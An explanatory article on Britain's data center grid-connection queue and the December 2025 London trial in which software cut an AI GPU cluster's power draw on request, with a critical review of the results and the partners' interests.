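# What the National Grid data center flexibility trial means for UK grid connections

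## Why do data centers wait years for a grid connection in Britain?

In December 2025, the network company National Grid and four partners (the software firm Emerald AI, the research institute EPRI, the cloud company Nebius and the chipmaker NVIDIA) tested whether a cluster of AI chips in London could cut its power draw on request. They published the results in March 2026 and argued that data centers that can do this should get faster and larger grid connections. How much of the delay a flexible data center could avoid depends on what makes connections slow.

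A data center is a building full of computer servers. One that draws 100 megawatts (MW) around the clock uses about as much electricity in a year as 300,000 British homes, and many of the projects waiting for a connection in Britain are several times that size.

### Who owns, runs and regulates the grid

National Grid Electricity Transmission (NGET), part of National Grid, owns the high-voltage transmission network in England and Wales. Two other companies own the Scottish transmission lines, and distribution network operators own the lower-voltage local networks. The National Energy System Operator (NESO), a public body, balances supply and demand and manages the queue for transmission connections, but owns none of these networks. NESO's *Connections Reform Results* compares transmission lines to motorways and local networks to A and B roads.

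Ofgem, the energy regulator for Great Britain, licenses the network companies and approves or rejects changes to the industry codes, which set the terms of access to the grid. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero (DESNZ) sets policy. A December 2025 law also gives the energy secretary and Ofgem's governing authority a time-limited power to rewrite those codes, and even individual connection agreements, to improve the connections process, according to the UK Government's *Accelerating electricity network connections for strategic demand* (2026).

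National Grid also ran the electricity system until October 2024, when the government bought its system operator business and turned it into NESO. NGET still assesses applications, designs the works and produces connection offers, as National Grid's *Connections Reform Phase 1* (2026) describes, but NESO leads the reform of the queue. National Grid calls for faster connections for flexible data centers, but as a network owner it would have to persuade NESO, Ofgem and DESNZ. Northern Ireland has a separate grid with its own operator and regulator, so "the UK connection queue" usually refers to the queue for Great Britain.

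### How planners fit in a large new load

A developer first requests a number of megawatts at a particular place. Requests to join the transmission network go to NESO, and the network owner studies them. The owner's engineers assume that the new site will draw its full requested power at the busiest hour of the year, typically a cold winter evening, because an ordinary contract would allow it to. They add this to the peak demand they already expect in the area.

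Then the engineers test what happens when equipment fails by removing components one at a time in a computer model and checking whether the rest can carry the load. Under a planning rule called N-1, supply must continue after the loss of any one major component, such as a transformer or a circuit. The Security and Quality of Supply Standard sets the rules for the transmission network, and Ofgem intends to update it with NESO as more large loads connect, according to Ofgem's *Demand Connections Reform* (2026).

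Headroom is the extra power that a part of the network can supply at its busiest hour without overloading. A site that needs more than this has to wait for reinforcement, which means installing new or larger lines, cables, transformers and substations.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that three transformers feed an area and each can carry 240 MW. Planners must allow for the failure of one, so they count on 480 MW rather than the full 720 MW. If the area's winter peak is 400 MW, the headroom is 80 MW. A data center that asks for 100 MW would exceed that by 20 MW and has to wait for a fourth transformer. Yet the overload would occur only if a transformer failed while the rest of the area was drawing more than 380 MW, which might happen in a handful of hours a year or in none. On this simple arithmetic, a data center that could reliably cut its demand by 20 MW in those hours would fit on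 the existing equipment.

The planners also have to allow for projects further up the queue. If an earlier applicant in the same area holds an agreement for 60 of those 80 MW, only 20 MW remain for the next one, even if the first applicant never builds.

The type of connection determines how strictly this applies. With a firm connection, the network must be able to supply the customer's full agreed power at any time, including during standard faults. With a non-firm connection, the grid operator may cut the customer's power when the network is short of capacity, usually without payment. With a phased connection, the agreed power rises in steps over several years.

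### The size of the queue

The demand queue is made up of projects waiting for a connection to draw power from the grid. In November 2024 it held contracts for 41 gigawatts (GW; one gigawatt is 1,000 MW), with 17 GW on the transmission network and 24 GW on local networks. By June 2025 it held 125 GW. Almost all of the growth was on transmission, which had reached 97 GW. The figures come from the Energy Networks Association, the network companies' trade body, and Ofgem first drew attention to them in an open letter to the industry, *Our response to the recent surge in demand connection applications* (2025).

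Data centers account for about 73 GW of the queue, across about 315 projects, according to Ofgem's consultation paper *Curate* (July 2026). Great Britain's total demand peaked at about 45 GW in 2025–26. The 206 projects of 100 MW or more make up 93% of the data center capacity, and the 40 largest, at 500 MW or more, make up 43%.

Developers are very unlikely to build all of this. Ofgem estimated the cost at £693 billion, or about 23% of the UK's annual economic output, based on an average of £9.5 million per megawatt. For comparison, it cited a February 2026 Bloomberg estimate that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft would together spend around $650 billion on AI infrastructure worldwide that year.

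A newer count, which Ofgem published on 7 December 2026, is slightly higher, at 75.8 GW of data centers in 373 projects, with 8.2 GW scheduled to connect by 2030. Campbell (2026) reported these figures for the campaign group Foxglove in *Data centre electricity requests reach 150% of UK peak demand, regulator finds*. The 150% in that title is based on a government figure of 51.5 GW for peak demand across the whole UK. Including Northern Ireland is not enough to explain why this figure is higher than Ofgem's 45 GW. The two figures probably also differ in how they treat demand met by small generators on local networks.

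Published figures for the data center share vary more widely than this, partly because they cover different projects and partly because they use different totals. NESO's voluntary survey, launched in November 2025, found 50.8 GW of data centers but covered only customers with transmission agreements. Ofgem's figure of 73 GW also includes local networks, and it draws on a compulsory request for information that NESO sent to transmission projects in March 2026. Data centers made up 55% of the capacity in NESO's survey, according to its *Demand Call for Input (CFI) High Level Summary* (2026), but that total included 21 GW of energy storage that NESO does not count as part of the demand queue. Without storage, the data center share rises to about 71%.

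The records are also poor. NESO has to publish a register of generators that hold connection agreements, but it has no such duty for demand and keeps no single list. Replying to an information request in March 2026, NESO (2026) could find only about 20 GW labeled as transmission-connected demand in its queue datasets, and warned that the total could change substantially once it had finished categorizing projects. Ofgem's press release for the July consultation attributes "at least 80GWs" to data centers near the top and around 73 GW further down, without explaining the difference. The 73 GW figure has the clearest sourcing, though it combines data from 2026 with a queue total from June 2025.

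The length of the wait is harder to establish than the number of projects. NESO says projects that were ready to build waited up to 10 years under the old rules. *Ofgem outlines next steps for demand connections reforms*, from the technology trade body techUK, says data centers wait up to 8 years. Both figures are upper limits, not averages. Respondents to NESO's survey mostly had connection dates between 2027 and 2035, and about 40% of projects were under strong pressure to connect before 2030. *Nvidia-backed Neocloud Nscale faces years of delay* (Cawley, 2026) reports that Nscale, which rents out AI computing power, faces years of delay at its UK site because it cannot get enough power from the grid. The site is billed as the country's largest AI supercomputer. A proper measure of delay would compare the connection dates customers request with the dates they receive. NESO's *Timely Connections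 Report* does this for some offers, but leaves out those from the recent queue reform because NESO did not record the requested dates.

### What causes the delay

Speculative projects have attracted most of the political attention. Ofgem uses the term for projects with no credible end user, or whose developer shows no credible intention or ability to finish them. It also worries about "non-viable" projects, which are unlikely to get planning permission, finance or a final decision to invest. Developers have strong incentives to join the queue. They have traditionally paid little more than the cost of studies and administration to apply, while land with planning permission and a grid connection is worth much more than land without them. A connection agreement allows its holder to build but doesn't require it. Some developers therefore hold several sites as a hedge and need to sell only one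 or a few of them to make a return. Others have changed their plans in pursuit of higher returns. At least 9 GW of the data centers in the transmission queue started out as battery projects, whose developers switched between May 2024 and August 2025.

These projects do harm even if nobody builds them. Planners must reserve headroom for them, as in the example above, and may design grid reinforcement for demand that never appears. Engineers must also study them, which leaves less time for other applicants.

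It is less clear how much of the queue is speculative. Only 32% of the data center projects in NESO's survey had secured a customer for their computing power. Lacking a customer can be a sign of speculation under Ofgem's definition, but it can also result from the delay, since many of the developers without one told NESO that customers would not sign until the grid offered a firm date. Developers of 71 data center projects, totaling a little over 20 GW, reported that they had financial commitment and a final investment decision. NESO cautions that the answers represent developers' intentions and that it has not confirmed that the projects are deliverable. If those answers are even roughly right, removing every speculative project would still leave far more serious demand than the 8.2 GW due to connect by 2030.

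The second cause is a lack of network capacity, which the UK Government blames on decades of underinvestment. The shortage is local, because spare capacity at a substation in one region can't supply a data center in another. The survey found demand clustered in Scotland, the Midlands and the South East.

Adding capacity then takes years, even when everyone agrees on what to build, because a new substation or line needs land, planning permission and equipment with long delivery times before construction can start. In September 2026 the National Audit Office, which examines public spending for Parliament, found that 50 of 56 transmission upgrades essential to the government's 2030 clean power plan were on course to finish later than their optimal date (Anthony at GridteamAI, 2026, *Grid queue cut to 283 gigawatts, dates slip*). The government, Ofgem and NESO were also not yet tracking whether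 connections were getting faster.

Britain is short of generation as well as network capacity. Even with a sufficient network connection, a data center can add to demand on a cold, windless evening when the country has little spare generation. Ofgem lists the time needed to build generation and networks among the reasons well-advanced projects cannot connect quickly enough, but does not say how much of the delay each causes. If the 8.2 GW of data centers due by 2030 all ran at full power during the winter peak, they would add nearly a fifth to peak demand of 45 GW.

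Ofgem also identifies a problem with the rules, which in February 2026 had no mechanism for moving a strategically important demand project ahead of the others.

A data center that can cut its power use on request eases only some of these problems. It may need less spare capacity at the busiest hour, and less generation if it also responds to national shortages. But somebody still has to build the substation and cables that connect it to the network, and its flexibility doesn't remove the speculative projects ahead of it in the queue.

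### What the queue reform did to demand projects

Until 2025, a project's place in the queue generally depended on when it applied. In April 2025 Ofgem approved a NESO reform, known as TMO4+, that replaced this system with a test of whether projects were ready and needed. A project that passes gets a "Gate 2" offer, which confirms its connection date and location. The rest get a "Gate 1" offer, which is only indicative. NESO applied the new test to the existing queue and announced the results in December 2025.

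For generation and storage the effect was drastic. More than 700 GW had been waiting, and NESO (2025) kept 283 GW in the new pipeline. Headlines about a queue cut to 283 GW refer to these projects and say nothing about data centers. On the demand side NESO kept 99 GW on the transmission network, about as much as had been waiting in June. (Anthony at GridteamAI gives 98.5 GW, which is the same total from NESO's results data before rounding.)

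The second half of the test applied only to generation and storage projects, which had to match the amounts of each technology in the government's Clean Power 2030 plan. Demand projects only had to show that they were ready, with evidence such as land rights. Ofgem defended leaving demand unrestricted in principle, given the government's aims for growth and decarbonization, but conceded that it had "unintentionally led to excessive growth in the demand queue". A place in the new pipeline also does not guarantee an early connection date. According to techUK, only around 13 GW of the 99 GW would receive priority.

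The exercise did not cover another 29 GW of demand on local networks. Customers there expected to move up the queue as other projects dropped out. But according to a paper for the Energy Networks Association (January 2026), the new system studies did not remodel this demand, and there was no plan to make these customers new offers, even where their existing connection dates fell in the mid to late 2030s.

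The transmission queue closed to new applications while NESO and the network companies worked through the revised offers. NESO meant to send all the offers by the end of September 2026, but Ofgem has agreed to extend the deadline to 31 January 2027 for projects due by 2035, and to 31 March for the last offers on local networks. Developers had complained about data problems and a lack of transparency, among other things, and pv magazine (2026) reported that Ofgem's review of NESO's performance in 2025–26 confirmed much of what they said.

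Ofgem says that about 7.8 GW of projects have moved forward by an average of six years since the wider reforms began. It hopes that the entry fee and progress checks it now proposes for data centers will have a similar effect on demand, which suggests that demand projects have benefited little so far. Physical constraints also limit what a shorter queue can do. Electrical Review's *Ofgem targets speculative data centre projects holding grid capacity* points out that when a project drops out, the capacity it held is in one particular place, and the next applicant may still need a new substation before it can use any of it.

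## What was tested in London, and how did the software cut the power?

The London trial tested software that reduces a data center's draw from the grid by slowing or pausing its computing, instead of switching to batteries or backup generators. The partners wanted to know whether a cluster of AI chips could reach a power level that someone outside the building had chosen, sometimes with no warning, while its most urgent jobs ran at close to full speed.

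### The cluster and its jobs

The cluster had 96 NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing. Together with the equipment around them, they drew about 130 kilowatts (kW). That is roughly the consumption of 400 British households, according to the technical report on the trial, *Power-Flexible AI Factories* (2026), by Emerald AI, EPRI, National Grid and Nebius. Nebius fits 32 of these GPUs into a rack, so the cluster was equivalent to three racks.

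Nebius's first British installation of these chips is at Longcross Park in Surrey, just outside London, with 4,000 GPUs in its first phase and 16 MW of capacity in all, according to BeBeez's *Nebius launches Nvidia GPU cluster in London, UK* (2025). The dates and the chips suggest that the trial took place there. If so, the partners controlled less than 1% of the site's capacity.

The trial ran for five days in December 2025, while Nebius was still bringing the site online. *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (Williams, Colangelo and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up paper by many of the same people, describes the cluster as operating under production conditions. EPRI's *Data Center Flexible Load Initiative (DCFlex)* specifies that the production cluster "was taken out of active production operation" for the tests. It ran stand-in jobs that Emerald AI and Nebius had chosen as typical of commercial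 work.

Most of these jobs were fine-tuning, or further training of an existing model on a narrower set of examples. The models were Meta's Llama 3 (in two sizes) and Llama 4 Scout, OpenAI's GPT OSS 20B, and a version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 that handles images as well as text. Williams and colleagues also list batch inference, in which a trained model processes a large number of requests that don't need immediate answers. The March report lists only training jobs. Neither account includes a live service such as a chatbot, whose users would notice a delay within seconds.

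A scheduler picked jobs at random from the list and started a new one whenever chips came free. In most experiments, some jobs started and finished several times an hour, so the cluster's power draw kept changing even when nobody had asked for a cut. The control software, Emerald Conductor, did not receive the schedule in advance. This made the test harder than one with a fixed set of long jobs, whose power draw would have been easy to predict.

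### The requests from the grid side

NGET and EPRI sent the requests remotely, through an online portal that Emerald AI had built. Each dispatch event (one instruction to change power) specified:

- how many minutes' notice the cluster would get;
- the size of the cut;
- how quickly the cluster had to reach the new level;
- how long the whole event would last;
- how quickly the cluster could return to normal.

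The trial included 22 dispatch events over five days, with more than 200 power targets, or levels the cluster had to reach or hold. One event can contain many targets. For example, a signal that changes every five minutes sets 12 an hour. Two National Grid publications use these terms loosely. The press release, *UK-first trial of AI Grid Technology*, refers to more than 200 "grid events", and *Innovation Annual Summary 2025/26* describes the 96 chips as 96 "AI clusters".

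The partners based several of the scenarios on past events on the British grid. One replayed the surge of nearly 1 GW that followed England's match against Germany in the Euro 2020 football tournament, when millions of viewers put the kettle on at once. Another copied the emergency of 9 August 2019, when two large power plants lost 1.38 GW of output within seconds during a lightning storm and automatic protection then cut off about 1.1 million customers. In other tests, the cluster had to keep its power use 10% to 40% lower for two to ten hours, as it might during a long period of low wind, or adjust its use every five minutes to the carbon intensity of Britain's electricity. NGET and EPRI also sent four events within ten hours, at times they chose.

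Conductor got several minutes' notice of some events. For others, including the re-creation of the 2019 emergency, it got no notice and had to start cutting power immediately. The grid did not actually need any of these cuts at the time. NESO, which would call on data centers in a national shortage, was not a partner in the trial.

### How Emerald Conductor works

Conductor repeatedly reads the request, predicts how much power the cluster will draw, chooses which jobs to slow or pause, and then checks the meters and makes any corrections needed.

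The prediction is necessary because neither available measurement is good enough alone. NVIDIA's monitoring tool reports each GPU's power about every second, but leaves out the CPUs, network equipment and storage. Nebius's rack meters include these, but they reported only every 20 seconds or every minute, which is slow when a cut has to happen in under a minute. Emerald AI therefore built a model that estimates a whole rack's power from the GPU readings, and used the rack meters to train and check it.

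Next, Conductor has to know which jobs can wait. The fullest account of how it decides comes from an earlier trial in Phoenix, Arizona. There, Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues (2025), in *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets*, sorted jobs into four flexibility tiers, according to how much slowdown the customer would accept over three to six hours:

| Tier | Largest permitted cut in average speed |
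|---|---|
| Flex 0 | None |
| Flex 1 | 10% |
| Flex 2 | 25% |
| Flex 3 | 50% |

In London, Conductor based the tiers on the priorities jobs already had in SLURM, a widely used program for scheduling work on computer clusters. The London accounts do not state how much jobs in each tier could be slowed. The amount of power Conductor can cut depends on these priorities, and if every customer marked every job as urgent, it would have nothing to slow down.

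It then has two main ways to save power. The gentler one is a power cap, a software limit on the electricity a chip may draw. The chip runs at a lower frequency and voltage to stay under the cap, so the job continues more slowly. Caps take effect almost at once, and cutting the first few watts slows the job only a little. On the older chips in Phoenix, Colangelo and colleagues found modest slowdowns when the cap was near the chip's rated power and much larger ones as it was tightened.

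The other way is to pause a job. This saves more power per chip, but a training job first has to store a checkpoint, a copy of its progress that it can resume from. In Phoenix, Conductor could also move a job onto fewer chips.

How to divide the power reduction among jobs is a separate choice. The Phoenix team tried a "greedy" policy, which slows the most flexible jobs first to affect as few jobs as possible, and a "fair" policy, which spreads the slowdown across jobs according to how much each can tolerate. The fair policy with power caps alone kept average speed highest. In London, Conductor reduced power to lower-priority jobs first, but Williams and colleagues do not specify how it divided the reduction among them.

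In the Phoenix tests, engineers had measured beforehand how each job's speed and power responded to different limits. The main advance in London was that Conductor built these profiles, which Emerald AI calls "power signatures", while the jobs were running. With an unfamiliar type of job, Conductor can only apply a cap, wait for the meter readings and adjust. Once it has a signature, it can predict the effect of a cap and get close to the target on the first attempt. A commercial cloud would need this, since its operator can't measure every customer's job in advance.

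### Following one request through the loop

Suppose NGET asks for an hour-long 30% cut with no notice. The size of the cut matches the 2019 emergency test, but the details below are hypothetical and use round numbers. Assume the 96 GPUs draw 1 kW each and the other equipment draws 34 kW, for a total of 130 kW.

Conductor first converts the percentage into a power target. A 30% cut from 130 kW is 39 kW, so the cluster has to come down to 91 kW. If the other equipment keeps drawing 34 kW, GPU power has to fall from 96 kW to 57 kW, a cut of about 41%.

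Conductor then divides the power cut among the jobs according to their urgency. Suppose 16 GPUs are running urgent work, 56 are running jobs that can tolerate some delay, and 24 are running jobs that can stop. Conductor leaves the first 16 alone. It pauses the jobs on the last 24, which drop to an idle level of 250 watts each, saving 18 kW. To save the remaining 21 kW, it caps each of the other 56 GPUs at 625 watts.

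Conductor then checks the power draw. If one job finishes and another that uses more power takes its place, the next reading might be 93 kW instead of 91. Conductor can remove the extra 2 kW by lowering each of the 56 caps by about 36 watts. It has to keep making corrections like this for the full hour because jobs continue to start and finish.

When the event ends, the software gradually raises the caps and restarts the paused jobs. If everything resumed at once, the cluster could briefly draw more power than it had before the event, while the grid might still be short of power. The utilities in Phoenix required the cluster to avoid this "snap back".

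This saving is tiny by grid standards. The 100 MW data center in the earlier transformer example would have to cut 20 MW, about 500 times as much.

### The partners and what they stand to gain

Emerald AI did much of the testing of its own product. It built the portal, collected the power data and supplied 13 of the March report's 19 authors. Some checks came from outside the company. NGET and EPRI chose the events without telling Emerald AI in advance, and the rack readings came from Nebius. But all five partners had something to gain from a good result, and no independent body took part.

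The gain for Emerald AI is clear. Varun Sivaram, who had worked on climate policy in the Biden administration, started the company in 2024. *The fix for AI's power problem is turning it down* (Dina, 2026) reports that it raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.05 billion in August 2026, five months after the London results came out.

National Grid had two connections to the trial. NGET helped design and send the events, and wants evidence that it can rely on data centers to reduce their demand at busy times. The group's venture capital arm, National Grid Partners, owns a stake in Emerald AI, and National Grid announced the investment and the trial plan together in 2025. Steve Smith was both president of the venture arm and the group's chief strategy and regulation officer, according to National Grid Partners (2025). He also spoke for National Grid on the results, saying in the press release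 that the partners had shown that data centers could be connected and managed "without major new network capacity". National Grid's later innovation summary attributes almost the same statement to one of its engineers, but omits those five words.

National Grid took part in the trial as a member of DCFlex, EPRI's research program on flexible data centers. It paid for its membership through the Network Innovation Allowance, which Ofgem lets network companies spend on research and trials. National Grid Electricity Transmission spent £19.3 million of this allowance across all its projects in 2025–26. National Grid also partly owns the company whose product the program tested. It has disclosed both the funding and the ownership, but they are a reason to want confirmation from someone without a stake.

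NVIDIA made the chips and the tool that measured their power. Its venture arm, NVentures, has also invested in Emerald AI and took part again in the August 2026 funding round. Mercom India's *Emerald AI Raises $150 Million Series A Funding at $1.05 Billion Valuation* does not list National Grid Partners among the investors. NVIDIA's larger interest is in selling chips, which customers can't use without power. "Our goal is to have as much connected to the grid as possible," NVIDIA's Marc Spieler told Fortune (2026). In September 2026, the company launched an alliance with Google and Emerald AI to promote faster connections for flexible data centers (Parker, 2026, *Emerald AI, Google and NVIDIA Launch Alliance*).

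Nebius provided the cluster and helped to choose the jobs. It rents out computing power, so earlier connections would let it grow faster. Nebius (2026) has since announced about £1.7 billion of investment in three more British sites, which should reach a combined 65 MW in 2027. It made the most cautious of the five comments on the trial, saying that such tests "indicate how AI might operate more flexibly as part of the grid".

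EPRI, a non-profit, ran the trial as part of its DCFlex program. It launched DCFlex in October 2024 with founding members including Google, Meta, NVIDIA and several utilities (Smart Grid Observer, *EPRI’s Data Center Flexibility and Grid Reliability Initiative Expands to Europe*, 2025). By May 2026, the program had more than 65 members, including data center developers, equipment makers and grid operators. They work on flexible data center design, incentives and grid planning, and test ideas at working sites. EPRI (2026) counted nine demonstration sites in February.

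EPRI also wants the industry to adopt Flex MOSAIC, a method of describing flexibility that it released in March 2026. It sorts large electricity users into five classes based on how much notice they need, how deeply, how fast, for how long and how often they can cut their power use, and when they are available to do so. A planner could then specify the class that a particular substation needs without needing to know whether the cut will come from software or a battery. EPRI used the framework to design the London tests, then used the results to refine it.

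NGET and EPRI are now working on a follow-up, Project FLARE, with £124,391 from another Ofgem program, the Strategic Innovation Fund. The project will study how much network capacity flexible demand could free up and whether data center operators consider flexibility practical and desirable.

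## What did the trial find, and what did it leave untested?

Emerald AI, EPRI, National Grid and Nebius report that the London cluster reached every power level NGET and EPRI requested, and that its most urgent jobs kept running at close to full speed. The largest reduction in power was 40%. In the emergency test, the cluster cut its power by 30% within 40 seconds, fast enough for only some of the services that keep the British grid stable.

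### Results of each test

In the football test, the cluster's power fell as the replayed demand rose, and Conductor briefly slowed some lower-priority jobs. The partners say the surge followed a penalty shootout, but England beat Germany without one. NESO reports that demand rose by about 1 GW at half-time and about 1.6 GW after full-time, so the test probably replayed half-time. If data centers cut their power by 40%, offsetting a 1 GW surge would take data centers drawing 2.5 GW in total.

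In the surprise re-creation of the 2019 emergency, Conductor cut the cluster's power by 30% within 40 seconds. In another surprise test, it cut power by 40% in about a minute.

The partners describe only one of the cuts that lasted several hours in detail, a 10% cut for just over ten hours. For a 130 kW cluster, that reduces demand by 13 kW and saves about 130 kilowatt-hours in total, as much as the cluster uses in one hour at full power. The highest-priority jobs ran at 98.8% of their normal speed, losing about seven minutes of work in ten hours. Grid batteries typically run for two to four hours, so data centers could be useful in long shortages even if they cut their demand only modestly.

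Two of the four unannounced events within ten hours required immediate cuts in power use. The cluster made one cut in under 30 seconds and the other in about 70 seconds. It also sustained the cuts of several hours until they ended.

The last test used a five-minute signal based on carbon intensity, the carbon dioxide emitted per unit of electricity generated. The cluster drew less power when Britain's electricity was dirtier and more when it was cleaner. The partners did not estimate how much carbon this saved.

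### Why the published figures differ

National Grid wrote in its press release that the 30% cut took "roughly 30 seconds", but the technical report gives 40. The shorter figure may come from the four-event test, in which one immediate cut took about 30 seconds. In their June 2026 follow-up paper, Williams and colleagues kept the 40 seconds but described the cut as "approximately 30%". They also gave the times for the immediate cuts in the four-event test as under 40 seconds and one minute, instead of about 30 and 70 seconds.

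Press coverage made the results sound slightly better than the partners' own figures did. Enlit World's *AI demonstrates data centre demand management* reports cuts of "up to 40% in under a minute", but 40% was the largest cut, and the partners gave that response time for smaller ones.

Nebius's rack meters took readings every 20 seconds at best, too infrequently to show whether the emergency cut took 30 or 40 seconds. Any finer timing depends on the chips' own power readings and on Emerald AI's model. Forty seconds is the safer figure because both technical accounts use it.

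The 200 "grid events" in the press release, which Williams and colleagues call "power events" in their introduction, were power targets within the 22 dispatch events. Many of these targets were probably small steps within a longer test. The five-minute carbon signal alone could produce 200 targets in less than 17 hours. The partners don't publish how many targets came from each test, so the 22 dispatch events are a better guide to how often the system had to respond to a new request.

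Twenty-two successes are encouraging, but they are too few to establish high reliability. Software that failed in one event out of ten would still have about a 10% chance of getting through 22 independent events without a failure. The London events were also less varied than that calculation assumes, since they all took place on one cluster in one week. A data center may need to cut its demand because of a transformer failure only once in several years, but a network planner has to be able to rely on it when that happens.

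It is also unclear what counted as a success. The partners report 100% compliance with both the power targets and the required speeds, yet the cluster took 30 to 70 seconds to respond to requests that allowed no time for the power to come down. They must have allowed some margin, but they don't state how much.

### Could a data center have prevented the 2019 power cut?

Britain's grid runs at a frequency of about 50 hertz (Hz), or cycles per second. When a large power station stops suddenly, demand exceeds supply and the frequency falls. If it reaches 48.8 Hz, automatic equipment disconnects some customers to protect everyone else.

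The official timeline comes from the *Technical Report on the events of 9 August 2019* (2019) by ESO, NESO's predecessor. The table adds the London result to that timeline, on the generous assumption that the data center receives its instruction the moment lightning strikes.

| Seconds after the strike | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | Lightning hits a transmission line north of London |
| 1 | The grid has lost 1,481 MW of generation |
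| 25 | Backup power stops the fall in frequency at 49.1 Hz |
| 40 | The London cluster would complete its 30% cut |
| 45 | The frequency recovers to 49.2 Hz |
| 58 | A gas turbine at Little Barford power station stops, with the loss of another 210 MW |
| 76 | The frequency reaches 48.8 Hz and automatic equipment disconnects 931 MW of demand |
| 282 | The frequency returns to 50 Hz |

The partners write that two large plants lost 1.38 GW "within seconds" in 2019, but those plants lost only 981 MW at first. Most of the other 500 MW of early losses came from small generators on local networks, whose protective equipment switched them off. The two plants' losses reached 1.38 GW only after 85 seconds, by which time customers had already lost power.

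A data center that took 40 seconds to respond could not have helped stop the initial fall, which ended 25 seconds after the lightning strike. It might have helped prevent the power cut, which came 76 seconds after the strike, but only if the control room had recognized the emergency and sent an instruction within the first 36 seconds.

This would have been possible but tight. ESO started calling on one type of standby reserve at 16:53, at least 27 seconds after the strike. If it had instructed data centers then, a 40-second response would have arrived with nine seconds to spare, but the 70-second response from the four-event test would have arrived 21 seconds too late.

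Fairly little extra power would have kept customers from losing supply. *An Analysis of the August 9th 2019 GB Transmission System Frequency Incident* (MacIver, Bell and Nedd, 2021) reconstructs the event in a computer model and estimates that the companies ESO had contracted to provide backup power delivered only about 81% of what they had promised. Another 120 MW from the faster providers would have stopped the fall in frequency at about 48.87 Hz, just above the level at which customers lose power. If every provider had delivered in full, adding about 260 MW, the frequency would have stayed above 49 Hz.

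If each cut its power use by 30%, data centers drawing a total of 400 MW could have supplied 120 MW of cuts, and supplying 260 MW would have taken data centers drawing almost 870 MW. The real requirement would probably be higher, because most of the extra power in the model arrived in less than 40 seconds. A record of reliable delivery matters as much as speed, because in 2019 Britain had contracted for enough backup power to avoid the power cut, but some of it failed to arrive.

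### Which grid services are slow enough for a data center?

NESO now pays for several services that correct sudden imbalances. Frequency response services start automatically when the frequency moves, while reserve services start when the control room instructs them to. NESO gives their deadlines in *Dynamic Services (DC/DM/DR)*, *Static Firm Frequency Response (SFFR)*, *Quick Reserve (Phase 2) Guidance Document* (2026) and *Slow Reserve*.

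| Service | Time allowed for full delivery | Was the London cluster fast enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic Containment and Dynamic Moderation | 1 second | No |
| Dynamic Regulation | 10 seconds | No |
| Static Firm Frequency Response | 30 seconds | Not in the emergency test |
| Quick Reserve | 1 minute | Yes in the emergency test, but not in the 70-second event |
| Slow Reserve | 15 minutes | Yes |

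The partners' description of the cluster's speed as "comparable to industrial battery storage" is misleading for the fastest services that batteries can provide. A battery selling Dynamic Containment must deliver its full power within one second, 40 times faster than the London cluster in the emergency test.

The London cluster was only slightly too slow for static response, but it would also need a different trigger. A provider needs equipment that detects when the frequency has fallen to a set level, which NESO's *Static FFR Testing Guidance* gives as 49.65 Hz. The cluster instead reduced its power use when it received instructions from a web portal. Detecting the frequency on site would save the time a control room needs to send a message.

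Quick Reserve is the closest match, though speed is only one of the conditions. NESO uses it for surges in demand during televised events, among other things, and in September 2025 held the first auction open to sites outside its main balancing market.

A provider must offer at least 1 MW, which would take 26 clusters of the London size if each cut its power by 30%. It must also meter its power every second, far more often than Nebius's rack meters did. NESO penalizes providers that deliver less than 95% of what they promised. A data center that promised a 30% cut and delivered 28% would miss that threshold, so "approximately 30%" would not be precise enough for a contract.

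A Quick Reserve provider must also declare an hour ahead how much power it expects to use, so that NESO can measure the cut against that figure. This could be difficult for a cluster like the one in London, where jobs started and finished several times an hour. The partners don't describe a test of how well Conductor could forecast the cluster's normal power use an hour ahead.

Slow Reserve has a much easier deadline to meet. The service started a few weeks after the London results came out, on 31 March 2026, according to NESO's *Designation Notice for SR Go-Live Date* (2026).

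All of these services help balance supply and demand across the country, whereas whether a data center can connect sooner usually depends on local network capacity. The partners argue that fast emergency response is one of the best reasons to connect flexible data centers sooner, but the emergency they simulated was a national loss of generation. Neither technical account describes a test based on the limits of a particular substation or line.

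### What the trial did not test

The trial did not test a cut deeper than 40%. Under the partners' definition of a non-firm connection, however, the grid operator can cut a customer's power by up to 100%. A data center that could reduce its computing load by only 40% would need another way to cover the rest, such as shutting down more computers or switching to backup power.

The results for long cuts are also incomplete. The partners report that the cluster held every requested cut of 10% to 40% for two to ten hours, but they don't say how long it held the deepest ones. A 40% cut would be much less disruptive for two hours than for ten. The 98.8% figure for job performance comes from the ten-hour test at 10%, so it may not apply to urgent jobs during a deeper cut of the same length.

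That figure also doesn't measure the effect on the data center as a whole. Conductor protected the urgent jobs by making the others wait, but the written results don't include the total amount of work those other jobs lost or the share of jobs on the cluster that were urgent. Without these figures, a data center company can't work out how much computing it would have to give up for each megawatt it saved.

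The task was also easier because none of the jobs was a live service. The partners report that high-priority work continued without "latency spikes", or sudden delays, during the football test, but fine-tuning jobs have no waiting users who would notice a delay.

The June paper partly addresses this gap with a separate test in the United States. Williams and colleagues used two Oracle data centers, in Ashburn, Virginia, and Chicago. Each had a 60 kW cluster of 80 older NVIDIA H100 chips running the same language model. The team limited every chip in Ashburn to 375 watts and took some out of service, while software sent more of the incoming requests to Chicago.

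The researchers lowered the power in Ashburn over 15 minutes and kept it down for three hours. The average wait for a reply to start there rose by about 30 milliseconds, which a user would be unlikely to notice. Chicago's power rose by 3.1 kW as it took on the extra work, and waiting times there jumped briefly until more chips came into use.

This is useful evidence that a chatbot or similar service could help relieve a local shortage of power. However, a benchmarking program generated the requests, although Williams and colleagues describe the test in their introduction as moving 10% of "live inference traffic". The reduction was also gradual, taking 15 minutes, so the trial doesn't show whether a live service could respond to an emergency within a minute. The method also needs spare chips elsewhere. Moving work from a London data center to another British city would ease the strain on London's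 network but do little in a national shortage.

The results are also limited because the partners measured only the power used by the racks of computers, while a grid operator would measure the whole building, including its cooling. If, for example, cooling and other building equipment used another 26 kW, and this did not fall when the computers slowed down, the 39 kW saved in the emergency test would be 25% of the building's power, compared with 30% of the racks' power.

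The simulated requests came through Emerald AI's own portal, so the trial did not test the communication links that NESO's control room would use. It also did not test whether a data center would respond as promised if a customer had an urgent deadline and would lose money from the delay.

The June paper has no independent authors. Thirteen of its 18 authors work for Emerald AI, and the others work for EPRI, National Grid, NVIDIA and Oracle. Both technical accounts chart the cluster's power use but omit the readings an outside engineer would need to check the response times and the margin for success.

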